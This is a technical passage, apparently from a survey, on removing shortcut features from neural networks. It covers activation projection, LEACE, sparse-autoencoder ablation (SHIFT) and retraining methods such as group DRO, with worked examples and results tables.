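Without masking, both models learned to copy labels, so they did much worse on the duplicated data in the fair test, where they had no labels to copy. Their one-by-one scores on the same data were abnormally high during training. With masking, the duplicates made almost no difference, and both models also improved on the original data. Badran and Preisach tried other ways to block the leak, such as averaging a question's skills into a single entry. These also worked, but masking gave better results in most comparisons and was easier to add to existing models.

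How much the leak inflates a score depends on the dataset. *pyKT* (2022), a software library for comparing knowledge tracing models, reports the difference between one-by-one and all-in-one accuracy. For DKT, the difference was 5.1 percentage points on ASSISTments2009 and 8.2 on Algebra2005, but only 0.05 on Bridge2006, presumably because few Bridge2006 questions have more than one skill. Counting the entries per question before training is therefore a quick way to estimate how serious the leak could be.

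## Removing the shortcut inside the model

Shortcuts that are spread across the input are harder to remove than a copyright tag, which a developer can cut out of a photograph. For example, a scanner's tint covers the whole image, and a biography can reveal someone's gender through dozens of words. Inside the model, such a shortcut may correspond to a direction in the activations or to a small group of sparse autoencoder latents. The developer can then edit the activations instead of the input.

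### Projection

One can picture a layer's activations for one input, $h$, as a point in space. Suppose the shortcut moves this point along a direction $v$ of length 1. The dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how far $h$ extends in that direction, and projection subtracts that part:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

With $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the dot product is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. Subtracting $2v$ from $h$ gives $(2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. The dot product of this new vector with $v$ is zero, so the later layers receive no component along that direction.

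Suppose the later layers read the core signal along $(1, 0)$, so they use only the first number. That number falls from 2 to 0.8 because the two directions overlap.

Some of this drop is intended. $h$ can be written as 1.25 units of the core direction plus 1.25 units of the shortcut direction, so 0.75 of the original reading came from the shortcut. But the core signal's contribution also falls, from 1.25 to 0.8, because projection keeps only a share $1 - c^2$ of it, where $c$ is the dot product of the two directions. Here that share is $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64%. Projection would remove only 1% of the core signal if $c$ were 0.1, but 81% if $c$ were 0.9.

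### Class Artifact Compensation

Before using projection, a developer needs to find the direction to remove. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, which also extended the clustering of heat maps to ImageNet, describes a method called Class Artifact Compensation that finds this direction from examples.

1. Take images of one class and divide them into those with the shortcut and those without, for instance by using the heat-map clusters.
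2. Record the network's activations for these images at a chosen layer.
3. Train a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide gap between two groups, to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the direction $v$.
4. Move activations to a fixed position along $v$, given by a reference point $z$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + (z \cdot v)\,v$$

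Taking all the images from one class keeps the classifier from separating them by the kind of object they show.

The projective form of the method sets $z$ to the average of the clean images. Plain projection instead sets the position along $v$ to zero, which may be unusual for a clean image, much as "no order" was a bad replacement value for the sepsis model. If clean images average 0.5 along $v$, the example above gives $(1.1, -0.2)$ instead of $(0.8, -0.6)$. The edit is an extra step in the finished network, which needs no further training.

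In the augmentative form, $z$ is the average of the images that have the shortcut. The developer uses the edit to add the shortcut to a random share of the training examples from every class, so that it no longer predicts the class. The developer then continues training the later layers, keeping the earlier layers fixed so that $v$ keeps its meaning.

Delzer and Bender explain that only the augmentative form needs more training, because the original model was not trained on images from other classes that contain the shortcut and so misclassifies them. The projective form produces clean images, which the model can already classify. A later variant of the method instead penalizes the model for responding to the direction.

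The researchers tested both forms on VGG-16, an older image network, using 100 ImageNet classes. Some shortcuts were simple enough to paste into any picture, such as a puzzle-piece pattern that covered many of the images labeled "jigsaw puzzle". When the researchers pasted this pattern into every validation image, accuracy collapsed for a network given ordinary extra training but reached about 50% for one trained with the augmentative form. A watermark from pictures of garbage trucks hardly affected either network, so the model had probably not relied on it much.

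Other shortcuts are hard to paste into an image, such as the mannequin heads that appear in many pictures of stoles. For these, the researchers added the direction $v$ to the activations of every validation image. At one middle layer, this lowered the average score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. The projective form brought the correct class back to 0.87 and "stole" back to 0.11.

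That recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because projecting out a direction cancels a shift along it whether or not the direction represents mannequin heads. The paper acknowledges this problem and adds heat maps, which show less relevance on the mannequin heads after the correction. A test on real pictures of other objects beside mannequin heads would be more convincing.

The best layer for a correction depended on the shortcut, so a developer has to try several. Corrections for a laptop lid drawn from a fixed angle were most precise at an early layer, while those for mannequin heads were most precise at a late one.

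The skin-lesion results have the same weakness. The network had learned to treat colored patches beside a lesion as a sign of a harmless mole, so a patch next to a melanoma could cause it to miss the cancer. Adding the patch direction at a late layer cut the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11, and the projective form of the correction largely reversed the drop. In real images with patches, the correction shifted the heat maps from the patches to the lesion. Applying it at an earlier layer sometimes reduced the relevance of the lesion itself.

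A direction estimated from one class may not work in another. In a set of face photographs, a model used shirt collars as a sign that someone was a man. The researchers estimated the collar direction from pictures of men, and it apparently also captured visible ears. After the correction, collars lost relevance in pictures of men, but not reliably in pictures of women, where the shortcut causes the errors.

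### Linear concept erasure

Projecting out the direction that a classifier uses may not remove everything that separates the two groups. Linear concept erasure aims to guarantee that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the activations better than a constant guess. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) call such a concept linearly guarded, and prove that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Equivalently, no coordinate of the activations covaries with the concept's label.

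Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change, among all edits that multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant. For a shortcut that is either present or absent, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that has an inverse, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

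where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\delta$ is the difference between the averages with and without the shortcut. The fraction estimates how much of the shortcut is in $x$, taking into account how the coordinates vary together. The formula then subtracts that much of $\delta$.

Suppose the shortcut raises the first of two coordinates by 1 on average and leaves the second unchanged. Both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. A least-squares classifier for the shortcut would read along $(1, -0.5)$, because subtracting half of the second coordinate cancels some of the noise in the first. Three edits give these results:

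| Edit | Distance left between the averages | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Project out the classifier's direction | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Project out the difference between the averages | 0 | 1.00 |
| LEACE | 0 | 0.75 |

Projecting out the classifier's direction leaves almost half of the original distance between the averages, so a new linear classifier could still detect the shortcut. Projecting out a support vector machine's direction can fail for the same reason. Projecting out the difference between the averages removes the distance but sets the first coordinate to a constant. LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that is predictable from the second.

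The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and the later layers of a network are not linear. If activations with the shortcut are at −1 and 1 in equal numbers and those without it are at 0, both groups average 0, but distance from zero separates them perfectly. A later layer could turn such a difference back into a linear one. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply LEACE to every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing.

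*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can rank the groups well after erasure. Suppose that nine in ten examples with the shortcut score 1, the tenth scores −9, and every example without it scores 0. Both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 0.9. A developer who checks an erased concept with AUROC may find a signal even though the guarantee holds.

The same paper distinguishes between equal averages over the whole dataset and equal averages within each class of the task. Suppose there are equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors. Women's activations differ from men's by $(1, 0)$ among nurses and by $(0, 1)$ among professors, so the overall difference is $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the activations vary equally in all directions, LEACE removes the direction of the overall difference and leaves differences of $(0.5, -0.5)$ among nurses and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ among professors.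 These cancel in the overall average, but anyone who knows the profession can still use them to infer gender. LEACE removes at most one direction for a binary concept, so it cannot remove both differences.

Erasure can also remove the core signal when the shortcut and the label are correlated. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), a method called SPLINCE addresses this by removing the covariance with the shortcut while preserving the covariance with the task label. These two conditions cannot both be met if every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor is a man. The gender and profession labels are then identical, so equalizing the average representations for gender also equalizes them for profession.

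### SHIFT

A person can tell gender from profession even when the labels cannot. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built a method on this, which they named SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). It uses sparse autoencoders, which write an activation as a sum of learned directions $v_i$, each multiplied by the strength $f_i$ of its latent, plus a constant and an error $\epsilon$:

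$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

SHIFT has four steps.

1. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each latent were zero, and keep the latents with large effects. Gradients give an approximate answer for all the latents without a separate run for each.
2. Have a person inspect each remaining latent and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant latents by subtracting $f_i(x)\,v_i$ from the activations.
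4. If accuracy on the task has suffered, train the classifier further on the original data.

Ablating a latent can do less damage than projection because it subtracts only the amount that the autoencoder assigns to that latent. In the example with $h = (2, 1)$, ablating a latent with a strength of 1.25 would leave $(2, 1) - 1.25 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.25, 0)$, which is exactly the core signal. This depends on the autoencoder splitting the activation correctly. If the latent doesn't activate on some examples that contain the shortcut, ablating it leaves those examples unchanged.

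Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

The first step selected 67 latents. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each one most strongly and at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. The texts came from a general collection, so this step required no labeled biographies of female professors or male nurses.

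The table gives accuracy in percent on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, ideally 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
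| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with further training nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, even though the further training used the same biased biographies. With most of the gender information gone, the classifier had to use profession to fit them. Choosing latents by human judgment worked as well overall as choosing them with gender labels, and better on the worst group. Removing individual neurons was much less effective, even when they were chosen with gender labels, presumably because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

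Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works without knowing the shortcut in advance, but this experiment hardly tests this claim, because they built the gender shortcut into the data themselves. A person who did not expect the shortcut might have judged some latents differently. The autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variance in the error term, which nobody can inspect this way and which could contain part of a shortcut.

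The approach extends to other models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biography task on three language models and compared SHIFT with CircuitLasso, a new method that finds the relevant latents by fitting a sparse linear model. CircuitLasso was about as accurate as SHIFT on professions and kept the gender score near 50%, but it needed fewer latents and much less computing time, especially on large models. Having fewer latents also means less work for the person who judges them.

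Joseph and colleagues improved CLIP's performance on the bird and celebrity photographs by suppressing latents. Suppression also worked against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture to change the model's answer. It was most effective in the middle layers. The researchers separately tested 12,000 latents from a late layer by setting them to a high value. Only 1,322 had a clear and specific effect on CLIP's output, so many latents may be of little use for such corrections.

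An average improvement can also hide harm to some groups. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) ablated latents in a language model that were connected with demographic stereotypes about professions. Bias fell substantially for some occupations and rose for others. Ablating the latents with the highest gender attributions reduced bias for a few occupations, such as cook and CEO, but left it unchanged for nearly all the rest.

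### A benchmark for removal

SHIFT needs a person to inspect every latent, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, automated the procedure as "spurious correlation removal". The test starts with a classifier that has learned both the intended signal and a shortcut. It ablates a fixed number of latents associated with the shortcut and measures accuracy on balanced data:

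$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the biased classifier, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. Using the profession accuracies from the SHIFT experiment before further training, the score is

$$\frac{88.5 - 61.9}{93.0 - 61.9} = \frac{26.6}{31.1} \approx 0.86$$

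The ablation closed 86% of the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and the oracle, a score of 0.86. A score of 0 means that the ablation did not change accuracy, and a negative score means that it lowered accuracy. The score becomes unreliable when the biased classifier is nearly as accurate as the oracle. If their accuracies were 90% and 93%, a chance difference of one percentage point would change the score by 0.33.

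Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and mostly reported results for ablating 20 latents. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the best design was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features at the same time. Most other designs got worse as the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. This is likely because a large autoencoder splits one concept among many narrow latents, so 20 of them no longer cover it. Ablating more latents did not eliminate the decline.

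The Matryoshka design had no such advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent concepts such as professions less clearly. Ranking autoencoders on a small model may therefore be a poor way to choose one for a large model.

Newer training methods have improved the scores, though not in every setting. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, tied the direction that activates each latent to the direction that the latent adds back to the activations. Their autoencoders scored higher than standard ones on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, they scored slightly lower than standard ones when up to about 110 latents were active at a time, and higher when more were active.

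In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined several autoencoders because each one finds only some of the features in a model's activations. The combinations removed shortcuts better than a single autoencoder. A developer who finds no latent for a suspected shortcut should therefore try another autoencoder before concluding that the model does not represent the shortcut.

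The benchmark measures how well a few latents isolate a shortcut that already has labels, but not whether a person could have discovered that shortcut by reading descriptions of the latents.

### Whether a removal carries over

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations learn different latents if they start from different random seeds. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether removing a latent from one autoencoder has the same effect as removing its closest match from another. The test used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three settings that differed in the model, the layer or the number of latents.

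Li matched the latents one to one by the similarity of the directions they add to the activations. Removing the original latent changes the model's output by $\Delta_1$, and removing its match changes it by $\Delta_2$. The error of the match, with both sums taken over the same test images, is

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum \lVert \Delta_2 - \Delta_1 \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \Delta_1 \rVert^2}$$

A removal counted as carrying over if the error was at most 0.25, so a match that changed the output in the same direction but by half as much would barely pass.

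Li tested 2,560 matched pairs in each setting, and removals carried over for 12% to 70% of them, depending on the setting. None carried over when Li shuffled the matches or used autoencoders whose directions had stayed random, so the successes were not due to chance. But in the worst setting, almost nine in ten removals depended on which autoencoder the researcher trained.

Two latents can add the same direction to different parts of an image, so comparing their directions is not enough to match them. The error at the edited layer is $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, where $r$ is the ratio of the latents' overall strengths, $c$ is the similarity of their directions, and $\rho$ measures how much they are active in the same places. With identical directions and equal strengths, a $\rho$ of 0.9 gives an error of 0.2, and a $\rho$ of 0.8 gives 0.4. Li found that this calculation wrongly predicted the outcome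 of the full test for at most 1.3% of the pairs on the main test images, so it can be used to screen matches with little computation.

The other autoencoder may have split the shortcut among several latents, so a failed match does not show that the shortcut is absent from it. Li also tested latents in general, not specifically those that represent shortcuts. Still, anyone who reports that a particular latent represents a shortcut should repeat the removal with autoencoders trained with other random seeds.

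### Choosing latents by their effect

Researchers often select latents whose activity correlates with the behavior they want to change, but this can pick latents that don't affect the behavior. If two latents always fire together but only the first affects the output, both have the same correlation with the output, and ablating the second does nothing.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-9B, a larger model in the same family. The model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that an activity-based score ranked first for this task barely changed that probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo, Li and Chen picked this case as an illustration, so it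 does not show how often the ranking fails.

A broader comparison covered four pairings of a language model with an autoencoder. It tested predictions of whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the output, counting only latents whose ablation had some effect. Predictions from the model's gradients were right in 91% to 97% of cases, and predictions from a linear probe in 17% to 35%.

The probe's figures are worse than a coin toss partly because it reads only the last position in the text, whereas an ablation removes a latent at nearly every position. The probe therefore predicts no change for a latent that is active only earlier in the text.

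SHIFT selects latents by their estimated effect, so this problem applies mainly to selection by correlation or by a probe. The gradient estimate takes one backward pass per text, but it is most accurate for small edits, and an ablation can be large. It makes sense to use the gradients to shorten the list of latents, then ablate each remaining one and measure the effect.

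## Training a model to ignore a shortcut that cannot be deleted

Some shortcuts overlap so much with the core signal that removing them from the data or the activations would damage the core signal too. Suppose a model should recognize blond hair, and most of the blond people in its training photographs are women. Gender shows in hairstyle, makeup, beards and face shape, so a developer cannot crop it out, and the directions for gender and hair color in the activations may well overlap. The developer can instead leave the shortcut in place and train the model to stop using it.

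Retraining can keep more of the core signal than projection alone. In the earlier example with activations of $(2, 1)$, projection reduced the core signal's contribution from 1.25 to 0.8. If the later layers can change, they can learn to read along $(1, -0.75)$, which gives zero for the shortcut direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the full 1.25 for the core signal. However, if the activations vary randomly by the same amount in every direction, the new reading is 1.25 times as noisy as the old one. It would be 2.3 times as noisy if the core and shortcut directions had a dot product of 0.9.

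### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a model can do well by sacrificing a small group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worst, where a group is a combination of label and shortcut:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

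Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a model to minimize its loss on whichever group of examples has the highest loss. Suppose a rule based on the shortcut has a loss of 0.1 on the 95% of examples where the shortcut matches the label and 2 on the rest, while a rule based on the core signal has a loss of 0.3 on all of them. Ordinary training selects the shortcut rule because its average loss is lower (0.195). Group DRO selects the core rule because its highest group loss is 0.3, compared with 2 for the shortcut rule.

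The method keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. It requires a group label for every training example, but not for the examples the model is used on after training.

The method fails when the network can memorize the small groups. The smallest group in the bird photographs has 56 training images, and a large network fits them all. Every group then has a training loss near zero, so minimizing the largest loss no longer improves the network. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent the perfect fit by penalizing the weights much more strongly or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, in percent. The shortcut is gender in the blond-hair task on the celebrity photographs, and negation in the sentence pairs.

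| Training | Birds, ordinary | Birds, group DRO | Celebrities, ordinary | Celebrities, group DRO | Sentence pairs, ordinary | Sentence pairs, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | | |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

On the photographs, restraining the network during ordinary training made it perform worse on the smallest groups, because a model that cannot fit every example fails on the rare ones first.

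Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. The added term is $0.13C$ for a group of 56 images and $0.017C$ for one of 3,500. On the birds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Drawing training examples equally from all groups is simpler and came close to group DRO on both sets of photographs, but on the sentence pairs it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

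### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core signal. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with gray. A network trained only on gray backgrounds reached 95.5%. The first network could evidently recognize the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

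Their method, deep feature reweighting, therefore keeps everything before the last layer fixed. If $\phi(x)$ is the input to that layer, the method fits new weights $W$ and $b$ on a small dataset $B$ in which all groups are the same size:

$$\min_{W,\,b} \sum_{(x,y)\in B} \ell(W\phi(x)+b,\; y)$$

This is logistic regression, so it takes minutes. It needs group labels only for $B$, which should consist of examples the network has not trained on.

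Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in networks trained from scratch, so the bird networks' ImageNet pretraining may not fully explain how well they represented birds. Each image stacked an easy digit, the shortcut, above a harder picture, the core signal. When the two always matched in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Training a new last layer still recovered the lower picture well if it was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the two matched in at most 99% of training images, a new last layer recovered all three kinds.

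Retraining only the last layer fails if the network has discarded the core signal before that layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore fits the new classifier to features selected from all the layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### Penalizing attributions

If someone can mark the irrelevant part of each input, the training loss can penalize the model for responding to it. A method from 2017 called "right for the right reasons" uses a mask $m$ that is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for relevant ones:

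$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\,\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f_\theta(x)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The middle term is the squared gradient over the masked region, and the last is an ordinary penalty on large weights.

A gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose a model switches its answer to "horse" whenever a tag is brighter than 0.5, and brightness has no other effect. At a brightness of 0.9, the gradient is zero, so the penalty is too, even though removing the tag would change the answer.

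*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) penalizes the largest gradient that any change of up to $\epsilon$ in the masked region can produce. Computing this exactly is infeasible for a large network, so one version of the method uses an upper bound. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Data | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Penalty on the upper bound |
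|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a planted marker | 22.4 | 85.4 | 94.7 |
| Skin lesions | 51.7 | 63.0 | 71.5 |
| Plants | 52.5 | 64.8 | 82.3 |

Masks take a lot of work to make, but Ghitu and colleagues found that masks for 20% of the training examples can be enough. A mask doesn't help when the shortcut covers the whole image, because the mask would cover the core signal too.

### Penalizing sensitivity to a direction

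For shortcuts without a location, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, apply the penalty to the activations. Their method, RR-ClArC, belongs to the same family as Class Artifact Compensation. If $a(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $\tilde f$ is the rest of the network and $h$ is the shortcut's direction, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h\big)^2$$

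The developer needs only a yes-or-no label for the shortcut on enough examples to find $h$. The developer then further trains only the layers after the chosen one.

Some ways of computing a shortcut's direction in the activations are much more accurate than others. Dreyer and colleagues used the covariance between the activations and the shortcut label. For a yes-or-no label, this direction points from the average activations without the shortcut to the average activations with it. When they inserted shortcuts into images, it had a similarity of over 0.9 to the average change in the activations, compared with less than 0.6 for directions taken from classifiers' weights.

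They then tested four shortcuts: increased brightness in hand X-rays, a nearly invisible message hidden in the pixel values of lesion images, a timestamp on ImageNet photographs, and collars in a hair-color task. The table shows VGG-16's accuracy in percent on images with the shortcut.

| Correction | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 34.9 | 43.5 | 82.8 |
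| Gradient penalty on pixels | 49.8 | 42.8 | 49.6 | 91.2 |
| Projection | 77.4 | 49.0 | 62.6 | 60.8 |
| Penalty on the direction | 77.7 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 92.6 |

Entanglement can make projection reduce accuracy. In the collar example, projection cut accuracy on images without collars from 93.7% to 56.6%, while the penalty left it at 93.6%.

The penalty can also apply to one class at a time. The timestamp was a shortcut for "tench", a kind of fish, but digits are valid evidence for "digital clock". Projection made the model worse at recognizing clocks and similar objects, whereas a penalty on only the "tench" output did not.

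The method still depends on local gradients, so the penalty can have little effect on a response that has leveled off. A strong penalty can also suppress useful features that lie along the same direction. In another network, accuracy on lesion images without the hidden message fell from 84.2% to 78.7%.

### Training on counterfactual images

Instead of changing the loss, a developer can create the examples that the data lack. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation does this with the help of a teacher, normally a human expert. Delzer and Bender describe the steps:

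1. For each image, generate a counterfactual that flips the model's answer.
2. Ask the teacher for the correct label of the changed image.
3. If the label has not really changed, add the image to the training data with its original label. A face that still isn't smiling but now has a bold watermark is an example.
4. Discard images whose label has really changed, since they mostly belong to groups that are already large.
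5. Train the model further on the enlarged dataset, and repeat if necessary.

Training uses the ordinary loss, but the new images weaken the link between the shortcut and the label. The method needs no group labels and can work even when the original data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. However, it needs a good image generator and a teacher who can label unusual images. It is also slow, and more classes make it slower because each pair needs its own counterfactuals.

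### A comparison with eight images per group

Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods when exceptions to the shortcut are very rare. They used five image tasks:

- squares, where the model judges a square's brightness and the shortcut is the background's brightness
- smiling faces, where the shortcut is how bold a watermark is
- blond hair, where the shortcut is gender
- breast cancer in tissue images, where the shortcut is the color cast of the hospital
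- the growth stage of ovarian follicles, where the shortcut is their size

The first four tasks each used only 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the images in each class, which left two rare groups. In the other version, the shortcut was present in half the images of one class and almost constant in the other class, which left one rare group. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The follicle data had 1,507 images and a weaker, natural correlation between the shortcut and the label.

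Every method started from the same ResNet-18, already trained on the biased data. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent. Every method except counterfactual distillation received the true group labels.

| Task | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Direction penalty | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
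| Squares, one | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, two | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, one | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, two | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, one | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
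| Cancer, two | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Cancer, one | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Counterfactual distillation was the most consistent method, with the highest average in six of the nine rows and the second highest in two. Its mean gain was 19 points, compared with 14 for the direction penalty, 11 for projection, 7 for group DRO and 4 for last-layer retraining. It failed on one version of the cancer data, and the researchers could not tell why because judging the generated tissue images takes an expert.

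Some of this method's lead comes from the setup, because its teacher model was trained on balanced data and gave it alone information that the biased images lacked. Bender also helped to invent the method. Last-layer retraining had to reuse 32 training images that the model in most cases already classified perfectly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. It did much better on the follicles, where it had 372 images and the model initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. Group DRO also started from a finished model instead of training a new one. The table is therefore a poor guide to how last-layer retraining and Group DRO perform with hundreds of examples in each group.

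### Why clustering and model selection failed

True group labels are rarely available. Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters heat maps. They could get usable labels for only five of the nine datasets.

| Task | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Direction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
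| Squares, one | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, two | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Cancer, one | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

The clusters were nearly perfect for the squares. For the smiling faces, one rare group had 10 members, but clustering assigned 30 faces to it, only 6 of them correctly. With so few examples, the heat maps of a rare group may have too little in common to form a cluster. Clusters can also form around other patterns that stand out more. Some cancer images had a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and the images clustered by the bar instead of the color cast. The blond-hair images often clustered by background color.

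Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew most of the clusters by hand after trying many settings. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and someone who didn't might never have found the same clusters.

Model selection failed because a rare group had only two validation images, so one image changed that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over four groups by 12.5. A model that is right on 30% of a rare group would get both images right 9% of the time. If a developer tried 100 settings that each produced such a model, and the models' errors were independent, about nine would score 100% on that group's validation images.

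This hurt the methods with many settings most. On the smiling faces with clustered labels, the direction penalty's selected model scored 57.0%, although another model among the top 20 would have done about as well as the best one with true labels. On the follicles, the selected model did worse than no correction. Projection also has many settings, but it improved average group accuracy in every test, even with bad labels. Last-layer retraining and group DRO have few settings, so their results depend less on luck.

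### When the explanation improves more than the model

A penalty on attributions trains the model to produce better explanations, so a better explanation afterward is weak evidence of a better model. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured the two separately in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a colored patch in the corner, a type of background that went with the label, or a color cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

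Four objectives each added one term to the ordinary loss. Here $E$ is a mask that marks the object, and $\xi$ is the gradient map, scaled to sum to 1.

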